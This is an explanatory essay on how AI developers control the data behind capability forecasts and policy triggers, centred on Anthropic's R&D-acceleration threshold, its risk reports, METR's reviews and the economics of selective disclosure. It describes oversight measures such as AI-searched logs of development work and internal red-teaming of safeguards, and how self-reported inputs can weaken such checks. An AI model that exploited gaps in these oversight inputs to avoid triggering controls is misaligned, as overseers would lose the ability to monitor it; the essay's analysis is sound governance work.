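# How AI developers control the data behind forecasts and policy triggers, and how to limit that control

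## What AI forecasts and triggers take from developers

An AI forecast estimates what AI systems will be able to do and when. Governments use forecasts to decide how urgently to prepare, and investors use them to decide where to put money. A trigger is a rule that requires an action once a forecast or measurement crosses a stated level, called the threshold. Both forecasts and triggers need data, and developers hold most of it. Developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The forecasts are about these same companies' progress, and the triggers may restrict their conduct.

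### How forecasts and triggers work

The most direct forecasting method is trend extrapolation, which means plotting past measurements against time, fitting a line and extending it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, gives each model a single capability score and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored about 162. Extending the line by a year gives a forecast of roughly 176 for June 2027, which is reliable only if the best score keeps rising at the same pace.

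Expert panels use judgement instead of the line. A researcher asks many specialists for the year by which they think a milestone has a 50 percent chance of happening, and takes the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median in the previous year's survey was 2060. The answers also depend heavily on wording. For the "full automation of labor", which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the 2023 median was 2116.

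In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen. A contract pays a dollar if it does, so a price of 30 cents implies that traders put the chance at about 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Some platforms use a scoring rule instead of money. On one of them, Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) moved from about 2070, as of 2020, to about 2033, as of early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues.

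*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime with a simple trigger, in which states prohibit every training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation. The measurement is the computation used, the threshold is the specified amount, and the action is the ban. Other triggers start a review instead. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink their slower scenarios once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that does AI research autonomously.

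### Training compute, internal results and release plans

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that computers store with a decimal point. In the discussion after the launch of its index, Epoch AI treated anything below 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) as small.

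A forecaster starts from the growth rate of compute, which Sarma and colleagues put at four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010, and projects a total for the next generation. Scaling laws, the observed links between more compute and better performance, turn that total into an expected level of ability. Correcting for better methods is difficult, because the same ability takes less compute every year, and Barnett's estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would therefore need somewhere between 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 a year from now, and nobody could say whether it would reach a threshold of 10^25. Developers can measure their own efficiency gains, but they leave many of the techniques behind them unpublished. Compute totals are also scarce. Epoch AI has much less FLOP data for closed models, whose developers do not release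 the model files, and its coverage is worst for recent ones.

Internal results are what a developer learns by testing its own models. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Forecasters track scores over time, but any one benchmark quickly stops being useful for this. In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-4 scored 92 percent in 2023 on a set of school-level maths problems and 1 percent on a set of competition problems. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91 percent on the competition set. Scores on the school-level set had almost no room left to rise with the improvement, and scores on the competition set barely separated GPT-4 from weaker models.

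A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's result on a benchmark follows

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model should get half marks. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, which puts easy and hard tests on a common scale. GPT-5 stands at 150 on it. One version of the index drew on 1,123 evaluations of 147 models, and Epoch AI notes that these include scores that developers reported as well as its own test runs. So even an index that an outsider calculates takes in some of its data from the companies it ranks.

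Pretraining loss is a different sort of internal result. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At each step the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity would be 4, the same quantity before taking the logarithm, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.

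Forecasters want the pretraining loss because it is available early. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. That stage can add a lot of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress.

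Release plans matter because outsiders date a model by the day it becomes public. Epoch's trend line uses release dates, so it leaves out unreleased models, even those that may already be in use inside the companies that built them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when products use it, and a forecast of one can be a poor forecast of the other. Someone who knew a developer's release schedule could say when the next public score will appear and how old the model will be by then. If a trigger takes effect only on release, the schedule also determines when the rule begins to apply.

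### How true figures can mislead an honest forecaster

Someone with a stake in an AI company can bias a forecast through their survey answers or market trades. Sarma and colleagues warn that thinly traded markets on distant questions are especially vulnerable to influence from participants with a lot of capital. This problem is old and has partial remedies. Organisers can keep track records, require people to declare their interests, and pool enough forecasters that one person's bias has little effect.

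Those remedies do little when the forecaster is honest but the developer publishes true information chosen for its effect on the forecast. This is selective disclosure, and it includes choosing when and in what form to publish a figure, as well as which figure to publish. Anthropic, for instance, has its own version of the capability index, which adds results from internal benchmarks, but has shared the scores only as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on numbers that a consulting statistician had to read off the plot.

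Averaging many forecasts does not correct for data that every forecaster lacks. Suppose the best public model scores 162 and a developer has an unreleased model that scores 170. A hundred forecasters who know only the public score estimate how the best model in existence, released or not, will score in a year. Public models will improve by 14 points in that time, and each forecaster adds their own estimate of this growth to 162, with a typical error of 6 points. If these errors are independent, averaging the forecasts cuts the typical error to 0.6 points, so the pooled forecast is very close to 176. But if the developer's best model also improves by 14 points, the right answer is 184. Every forecast leaves out the 8-point gap between the two models, so the average does too. Using a thousand forecasters would not remove this error, and their close agreement would make the wrong number look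 well supported.

Forecasters recently all worked from one company's figures, though there is no sign that the company was trying to mislead anyone. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

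Commentators disagree about what that means for a forecast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the jump is catching up, because OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep rise should not last long. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his suspicion but doubts it. The same post notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the graph if it doesn't correct for the change.

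A lasting acceleration, a one-off recovery and a flaw in the graph would lead to very different forecasts. Everyone arguing about which it is has the same 13 models and the same test set, which OpenAI took from its own code. Outside knowledge of the company's history helps a little, as gw's argument shows, but a few more measurements from OpenAI would add more than another ten commentators.

The same dependence weakens a common argument for trusting forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, markets and compute-based models have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they treat this agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence than any one method could give. But although the methods calculate differently, they use much of the same information, since experts, traders and modellers all react to the same published results. Sarma and colleagues also note that markets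 often move quickly after a major model release. Sometimes an estimate depends mostly on a single figure from a developer. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues, perhaps soundly, from standard economic assumptions that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic get done. The argument starts from Anthropic's own report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

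### Why developers might steer, and in which direction

A developer could try to steer forecasts in either direction, but optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, as Sarma and colleagues note. They also note that the firms that spend most on AI often make the boldest predictions. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A company can sincerely believe such a prediction and still benefit from it, so the benefit alone is not evidence of bad faith. It does give the company a reason to publish its most impressive results promptly.

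A trigger that restricts the developer creates the opposite incentive. In Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on shared ceilings for loss and some other measures. A developer that reached a ceiling would stop there until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Because a very good loss figure would stop work under such a rule, the developer would have a reason to report a worse one, or to get its gains somewhere the rule does not measure. Lorica relates that Anthropic has made the second point itself, saying that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. Sarma and colleagues also expect individual developers to be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI has automated their own research, partly because they are concerned about regulation and reputation.

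Competition gives developers a reason to withhold data, whatever their other motives. Pachocki admits that the loss figures give rivals a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and Kaplan writes that developers rarely share this kind of data. Even so, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days after OpenAI's, and four days after Don't Worry About the Vase had called on Anthropic to do so.

Because developers' motives conflict, a forecaster cannot correct for them by adjusting every estimate up or down by a fixed amount. The likely direction of the bias depends on the audience and on how close the developer is to a threshold. In the same month, a company may want to appear to be progressing quickly to its investors and slowly to a regulator.

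Some secrecy is also legitimate. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues for openness and criticizes Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. A reader replied that disclosure can leak sensitive information to other developers and hostile states, and that nobody has yet worked out how to get the benefits without the leaks. Disclosure can also undermine compute thresholds. If a developer published its most efficient training methods, others could build a dangerous model while staying under the threshold, and Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. A withheld figure may therefore hide bad or good news, protect a trade secret, or keep something dangerous out of circulation. The theory of disclosure addresses how much anyone can infer from the missing figure.

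An outsider who makes forecasts or writes triggers should first identify who controls each input and calculate how far selective disclosure could change the result. The next step is to estimate what is missing: how much compute a developer has used, how much weight its published results deserve, and which models and release plans it has not disclosed. If those estimates are too imprecise to act on, better data has to come from reporting requirements or from a trusted evaluator with access to the developer. The outsider should write the trigger last, because a rule that leaves developers with nothing to gain from withholding data has to account for all these findings.

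## Tracing each input of a trigger to whoever controls it

An outsider judging a trigger should first list its inputs, meaning every piece of data that someone needs before declaring the threshold crossed. Besides the measurement, most rules depend on a baseline, a list of which models count, a cut-off date and a definition of the key terms. Whoever controls any of these inputs can affect whether the trigger fires, so the outsider should ask the same six questions about each.

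| Question | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Who produces it? | The team that takes the measurement or makes the estimate |
| Who defines it? | Whoever chooses the unit, method and wording, and can change them |
| When do outsiders see it? | The delay between measurement and publication, and which version comes out |
| Who can delay, revise or withhold it? | Everyone with that power, and anyone whose consent they need |
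| What would checking cost? | The data, staff time and permission an outsider would need to repeat the work |
| Which way does the controller gain? | Whether a higher or lower value helps, and with which audience |

The party that produces an input is often not the one that defines it. Under a compute limit like the one Barnett describes, developers would count the operations in a training run, while states would decide which operations to include. Epoch AI defines its capability index, but developers supply some of the scores. An input deserves the most suspicion when one company produces it, defines it, gains from a particular value, and must give permission for anyone else to check it.

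### The wording of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a trigger for R&D acceleration, meaning how many times faster a developer's AI progress runs than in an earlier reference period. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, the threshold is met "if we determine" either that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or that there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

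Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" without significant AI contributions to the research. "Extended" means at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the faster pace is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", not just to more staff or compute, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

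According to a footnote, doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of scaleup into one. If a normal year multiplies training compute by 3 and the efficiency of the methods by 3, the "effective scaleup" is 9-fold, and doubling the rate makes it 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Crossing the threshold does not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to have several safeguards in place by then:

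- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic assessments of how its models behave
- internal testers who find more ways round its safeguards than its public bounty programmes do
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic has a firmer duty to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

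As worded, the acceleration route has at least four inputs: the current rate of progress, the baseline rate, the share of the speed-up that comes from AI, and the definition itself.

| | Current rate | Baseline rate | Share due to AI | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it? | Anthropic, from tests of its models | Anthropic, from its earlier models | Anthropic, from interviews, surveys and internal records | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose it |
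| Who defines it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's board approves it |
| When do outsiders see it? | In risk reports every 3–6 months, about a position up to 30 days old | In the same reports, partly as a chart | In the same reports, mostly in summary | By the day it takes effect |
| Who can delay, revise or withhold it? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
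| What would checking cost? | Access to unreleased models and private tests | Little for a rough estimate from public scores | Long interviews and access to internal records | An hour comparing two versions |
| Which value keeps the trigger from firing? | A lower one | A higher one | A lower one | A narrower one |

The last row covers only one of Anthropic's interests. Investors and recruits also see a high current rate as a sign that the company is doing well, and an early warning could support its public case for slowing the industry. But every column traces back to the same company, so an outsider can't use one of these inputs as an independent check on another.

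Anthropic has changed the definition twice since February. The February version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains on the policy's web page that readers could take this to mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April it chose the first meaning, which is much harder to achieve.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose capability used to rise by 14 index points a year, and would now rise by only 7 without AI tools because the remaining problems are harder. If AI tools bring the rate back up to 14, progress is twice as fast as it would be without them, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue at the same pace. The reasoning is sensible for a rule meant to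 catch runaway acceleration, and Anthropic published it, but the revision took effect one week before the cut-off date of the next risk report. Anyone who had forecast in March whether Anthropic would cross its threshold by August had made that forecast about the threshold as it was defined before the revision.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, no longer takes such thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects that if a model crosses one in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects developers to treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold, even when it technically hasn't. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when an event is about to test it.

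### The risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was more specific and put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

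METR's argument is stronger. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and its typical error is 0.2 in either direction. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 44 percent. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would reduce that chance, but hardly enough for a reader to ignore it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes the central estimate but omits how close it is to the threshold, so a public reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97.

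Anthropic had reasons to conclude that it had not crossed the threshold. It tested the substitution route with CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that the best internal model scored 62.8 percent, below the 85 percent that Anthropic sets as the mark for replacing its research staff. On the acceleration route, the models in its Mythos line scored several months ahead of the earlier trend, but Anthropic believes that AI did not cause the jump.

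It had argued the same about Mythos Preview, the first model of that line. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of that model's safety documentation, gives three reasons. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers. Early claims that AI had made large research discoveries did not hold up when investigated. The slope of the index also measures past work, since a new model's score reflects what went into building it, not what the model will contribute to its successor. This last point is as much a weakness in the indicator as a defence of Anthropic's argument, because the index will register AI's contribution late.

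Anthropic also regards the threshold as an early warning. It is most concerned about a year in which automation compounds and produces an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. If a normal year is 9-fold, as in the policy's example, a thousandfold year would be about 3.1 times the baseline rate and a ten-billionfold year about 10.5 times. A warning at twice the baseline rate is therefore well below the worst cases but fairly close to the mildest one.

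METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold at the time. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should trigger before the risk is high.

A day later, Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic and saw only the public text. She notes that Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

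Her reading relies on more recent evidence than the August report had, from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic in October. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. The condition about AI's share is easy to meet with that evidence, since the policy requires only that the link be plausible.

The baseline is less certain. Cotra describes the comparison period as the twelve months before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around the central estimate of 2. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch before AI contributed much, and the pace of that stretch may differ from the average of either period. For example, progress of 28 points a year would be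 an acceleration of 2 against an average of 14, but only 1.75 if the fastest stretch of three generations ran at 16. Cotra may well be right, but the published evidence does not settle which baseline Anthropic should use or what its value is.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider working only with public models would have put the company noticeably further from its threshold.

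### How a staff survey failed as an input

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had already scored near the top of most available tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on weaker evidence, a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

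METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company got this result. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Sixteen people could all have put the chance at 45 percent, and Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

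METR considered it plausible that the survey's wording would also lead employees to understate what the model could do. The introduction described the survey as a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only these five. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of them probably had misread the question, but people who answered "unlikely" could have misread it too, and nobody asked them to reconsider, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of those conversations.

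One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after follow-up and one did not answer. METR prepared a second review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the text, but recommends that readers use the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first issued it.

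The sample was also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had believed that the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 19 percent of the time. So even a properly worded survey with a unanimous result would have been weak evidence that no sizeable minority disagreed.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. The outside evidence existed only because the model was public. For a model that a company never releases, a survey like this one could be most of the available evidence.

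### Why personal speed-up is not R&D acceleration

Staff also estimate in surveys how much faster AI makes them. METR doubts these estimates because its randomised trials with software developers suggested that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. But even accurate estimates would measure the wrong thing.

If AI makes coding five times faster, a researcher who spends half the week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments can do the same work in 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of a week. The researcher may truthfully report a fivefold speed-up in coding, but the research moves only about 1.7 times as fast. Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code output almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

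Cotra works through the remaining steps from faster staff to faster AI progress. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods, and researchers speed up only the methods. Finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model that economists call Cobb-Douglas, with labour and experiment compute equally important, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour. If better methods account for half of normal progress, as in the 9-fold example from Anthropic's policy, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, then

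R&D acceleration = (1 + u^w) / 2

where u is how many times faster the staff work and w is the weight of labour in research, here one half. A fourfold speed-up gives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Reaching 2 takes a ninefold speed-up. This is why Anthropic could observe roughly fourfold productivity with Mythos Preview and say that it was far from doubling progress.

The required speed-up rises over time because researchers use up the easier ideas and need more labour for each further gain. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic would now need a speed-up of about 10. She points out that staff informally report about 12.

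The apparent confirmation depends heavily on w. With w at one half, a speed-up of 12 implies an acceleration of about 2.2, before any allowance for harder problems. If labour matters less and experiments more, so that w is 0.3, the same staff answers imply about 1.55. Nobody outside a developer can measure w well, and it is uncertain inside one too. Whether a trigger based on staff reports fires would therefore depend on an assumed value of w that its readers might never see.

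### Measuring, defining, timing and redacting

A developer can control an input by choosing what to measure, how to define it, when to publish it and how much to remove. These choices differ most in how much evidence they leave for outsiders.

Changes in definition are the easiest to detect. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with a log of the differences, and its board must approve each change. An outsider can compare the versions and recalculate under the old wording if the data are available.

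Timing is harder to judge from outside because some deadlines depend on the company's own decisions. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, so it can't miss the deadline until it has made that determination. Outside review adds to the delay. METR published its view of the July 15 models 113 days after that date, and at a doubled rate of 28 index points a year, the best model would have gained almost 9 points in that time.

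When a redaction is disclosed, readers know that something is missing but can tell little about its importance. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and, where it can, to give a brief reason, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. Since July it has had to show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

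The policy automatically requires a full outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the R&D threshold. If Anthropic concludes that the model falls just short, the policy doesn't automatically require the review that might have corrected that conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one. METR reviewed the August report anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation.

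If a developer chooses not to measure something, there may be no evidence for outsiders to request. In its review of the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research inputs, because these might show acceleration earlier than staff opinion does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since introduced figures for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. They are useful additions, but Anthropic selected all three, and none is the ratio of current to past progress on which its own threshold depends.

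## Calculating how far selective disclosure can move a forecast

When a developer publishes nothing about a dangerous capability, an outsider can treat the silence as evidence and calculate how much it should change a forecast. Economists worked out how to do this around 1980, mostly by studying sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. The calculation depends on a few quantities that an outsider can estimate for an AI developer, most importantly the chance that the developer has a result to hide.

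### Why hiding a result can give it away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may state the number, state a minimum or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by promising at least three. By the same reasoning, buyers should take a promise of at least six to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

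Economists call this process unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes by Smith, illustrates it with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclose their grades, an employer will assume the others average 2.9. Anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing too, which lowers the average of the rest to 2.45. This continues until only students at the very bottom have no reason to disclose.

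Like a seller with a full box, a developer with a safe model would publish its reassuring test result if everyone knew that it had tested the model. Outsiders could then treat silence as an admission of danger, and no law would have to require disclosure. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion as Grossman, but points out that it assumes buyers can verify both the product data and the seller's statement that there is nothing more to report.

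AI developers can break the argument at any of these points:

- **Outsiders know that the result exists.** A developer may never have run the test, or may have run it without telling anyone.
- **Publishing costs nothing.** Test results and loss figures can help rivals, as Pachocki admits of OpenAI's.
- **Outsiders can check what the developer publishes.** They can't rerun a test on an unreleased model.
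- **Outsiders know which way the developer wants to push them.** Often they can't be sure, because its motives conflict.
- **Readers draw the sceptical conclusion and can act on it.** Anthropic's R&D threshold depends on Anthropic's own determination, so nothing that an outsider infers from silence can fire it.

### Doubt about whether a test exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price but wouldn't harm the business if disclosed. His explanation, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have no news and can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't tell the two groups apart.

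The same reasoning applies to a trigger. Suppose outsiders put the chance that a new model exceeds some danger level at 0.30, and a trigger requires extra safeguards once that chance reaches 0.50. There is a probability p that the developer has run an accurate test. It publishes a reassuring result and says nothing about an alarming one.

Imagine 1,000 such models, with p at 0.5. About 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The developer tests half of each group and publishes 350 reassuring results. It is silent about the other 650 models, which consist of 350 safe models that it never tested, 150 dangerous ones that it never tested and 150 dangerous ones whose results it is hiding. So 300 of the 650 are dangerous, or 46 percent. For any p, the formula is

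P(danger | silence) = 0.30 / (1 − 0.7p)

The numerator is the share of models that are dangerous. The developer is always silent about these. The denominator is the share of all models it is silent about, which is every model except the safe ones it tested and cleared.

| Chance that the developer ran the test (p) | Chance of danger after silence | Does the trigger fire? | Naive reader's estimate |
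|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | No | 30% |
| 0.5 | 46% | No | 30% |
| 0.6 | 52% | Yes | 30% |
| 0.8 | 68% | Yes | 30% |
| 1 | 100% | Yes | 30% |

The naive reader hears nothing new and so stays at 30 percent throughout. At p = 0.8, that is less than half the correct estimate.

Silence begins to fire this trigger when p reaches about 0.57. With a starting chance q and a threshold t, the general condition is

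p ≥ (1 − q/t) / (1 − q)

If outsiders had started at 10 percent instead of 30, p would have to reach 0.89. A developer can therefore hide a bad result most safely when the danger seemed unlikely at first, because outsiders would have to be nearly certain that a test took place before the missing result raised their estimate enough.

Requiring the developer to say whether it ran the test would change the outcome, even if it still published only good results. At p = 0.5, outsiders could separate the 150 models with a hidden result, all of them dangerous, from the 500 untested models, each of which still has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. The trigger would then fire for those 150 models, whereas without the requirement it fires for none of the 1,000.

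The reporting duty has a drawback, which shows up at p = 0.6. Without the duty, silence alone fires the trigger for 580 models, of which 300 are dangerous and 280 are safe. With it, the trigger fires only for the 180 dangerous models that the developer has tested. This spares all the safe models but misses 120 untested dangerous ones. The duty also gives the developer a reason not to test, since an untested model stays below the threshold. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of this research, describes work on the same incentive, in which managers decide whether to gather information knowing that a rule may force them to report it. A reporting duty therefore also needs a rule for tests that a developer skips.

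### Estimating p

The p in the formula is the chance that the developer would have tested a safe model. How often the developer tests dangerous models doesn't matter, because it publishes nothing about them whether or not it tests them. If a developer mostly tests the models that already worry it, p is low, and silence is less alarming than its overall testing rate would suggest. If it runs the same test on every model and has published every previous result, p is close to 1, and a missing result should worry people a lot.

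An outsider who is unsure about p can put the average of the plausible values into the formula. If 0.4 and 0.8 seem equally likely, the average is 0.6 and the formula gives 52 percent. Applying the formula to each value and averaging the results gives about 55 percent, which is slightly too high because silence is itself some evidence that the developer doesn't test much.

Silence also becomes more informative with time. If p is 0.2 in the week a model comes out and 0.6 three months later, the chance of danger rises from 35 to 52 percent over those months without any announcement, so a forecast left unchanged for lack of news will be out of date.

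The example assumes a test that never makes mistakes, but a real test would make some. Suppose it flags 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. Some of the silence then comes from safe models that the test wrongly flags, while some dangerous models pass and the developer publishes the result. At p = 0.6, the chance of danger after silence is then 45 percent instead of 52, and the trigger does not fire. Silence would not fire it until p reached 0.70. Even if everyone knew that the developer had run the test, silence would imply a 77 percent chance of danger rather than certainty.

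### What publication costs the developer

In 1983, Verrecchia offered a different explanation for silence, that publishing a result can harm the publisher even when the news is good. His later survey gives information that would help competitors as the most persuasive example. Outsiders may then know that a result exists and still be unable to assume the worst when it is withheld.

Suppose that investors expect a developer's next model to gain between 0 and 20 points on a capability index, with every value equally likely. The developer wants to impress them, but publishing the score would help rivals, and it regards that harm as equal to losing 3 points of apparent gain. It will publish only if the true gain is at least 3 points above what investors would assume from silence. The numbers settle at a cut-off of 6. Gains below 6 stay hidden, the hidden gains average 3, and a developer with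 a gain of exactly 6 does equally well either way. In Smith's notation, the cut-off T satisfies

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

where c is the cost of publishing, x is the true gain and the right-hand side is the average gain among developers that stay silent. Once the cost reaches 10 points, no developer publishes anything, and silence leaves the forecast at 10, where it started.

In the 0.30 example, the effect of cost is to make the developer hide some reassuring results too. If it would publish only a share s of them, the formula becomes

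P(danger | silence) = 0.30 / (1 − 0.7ps)

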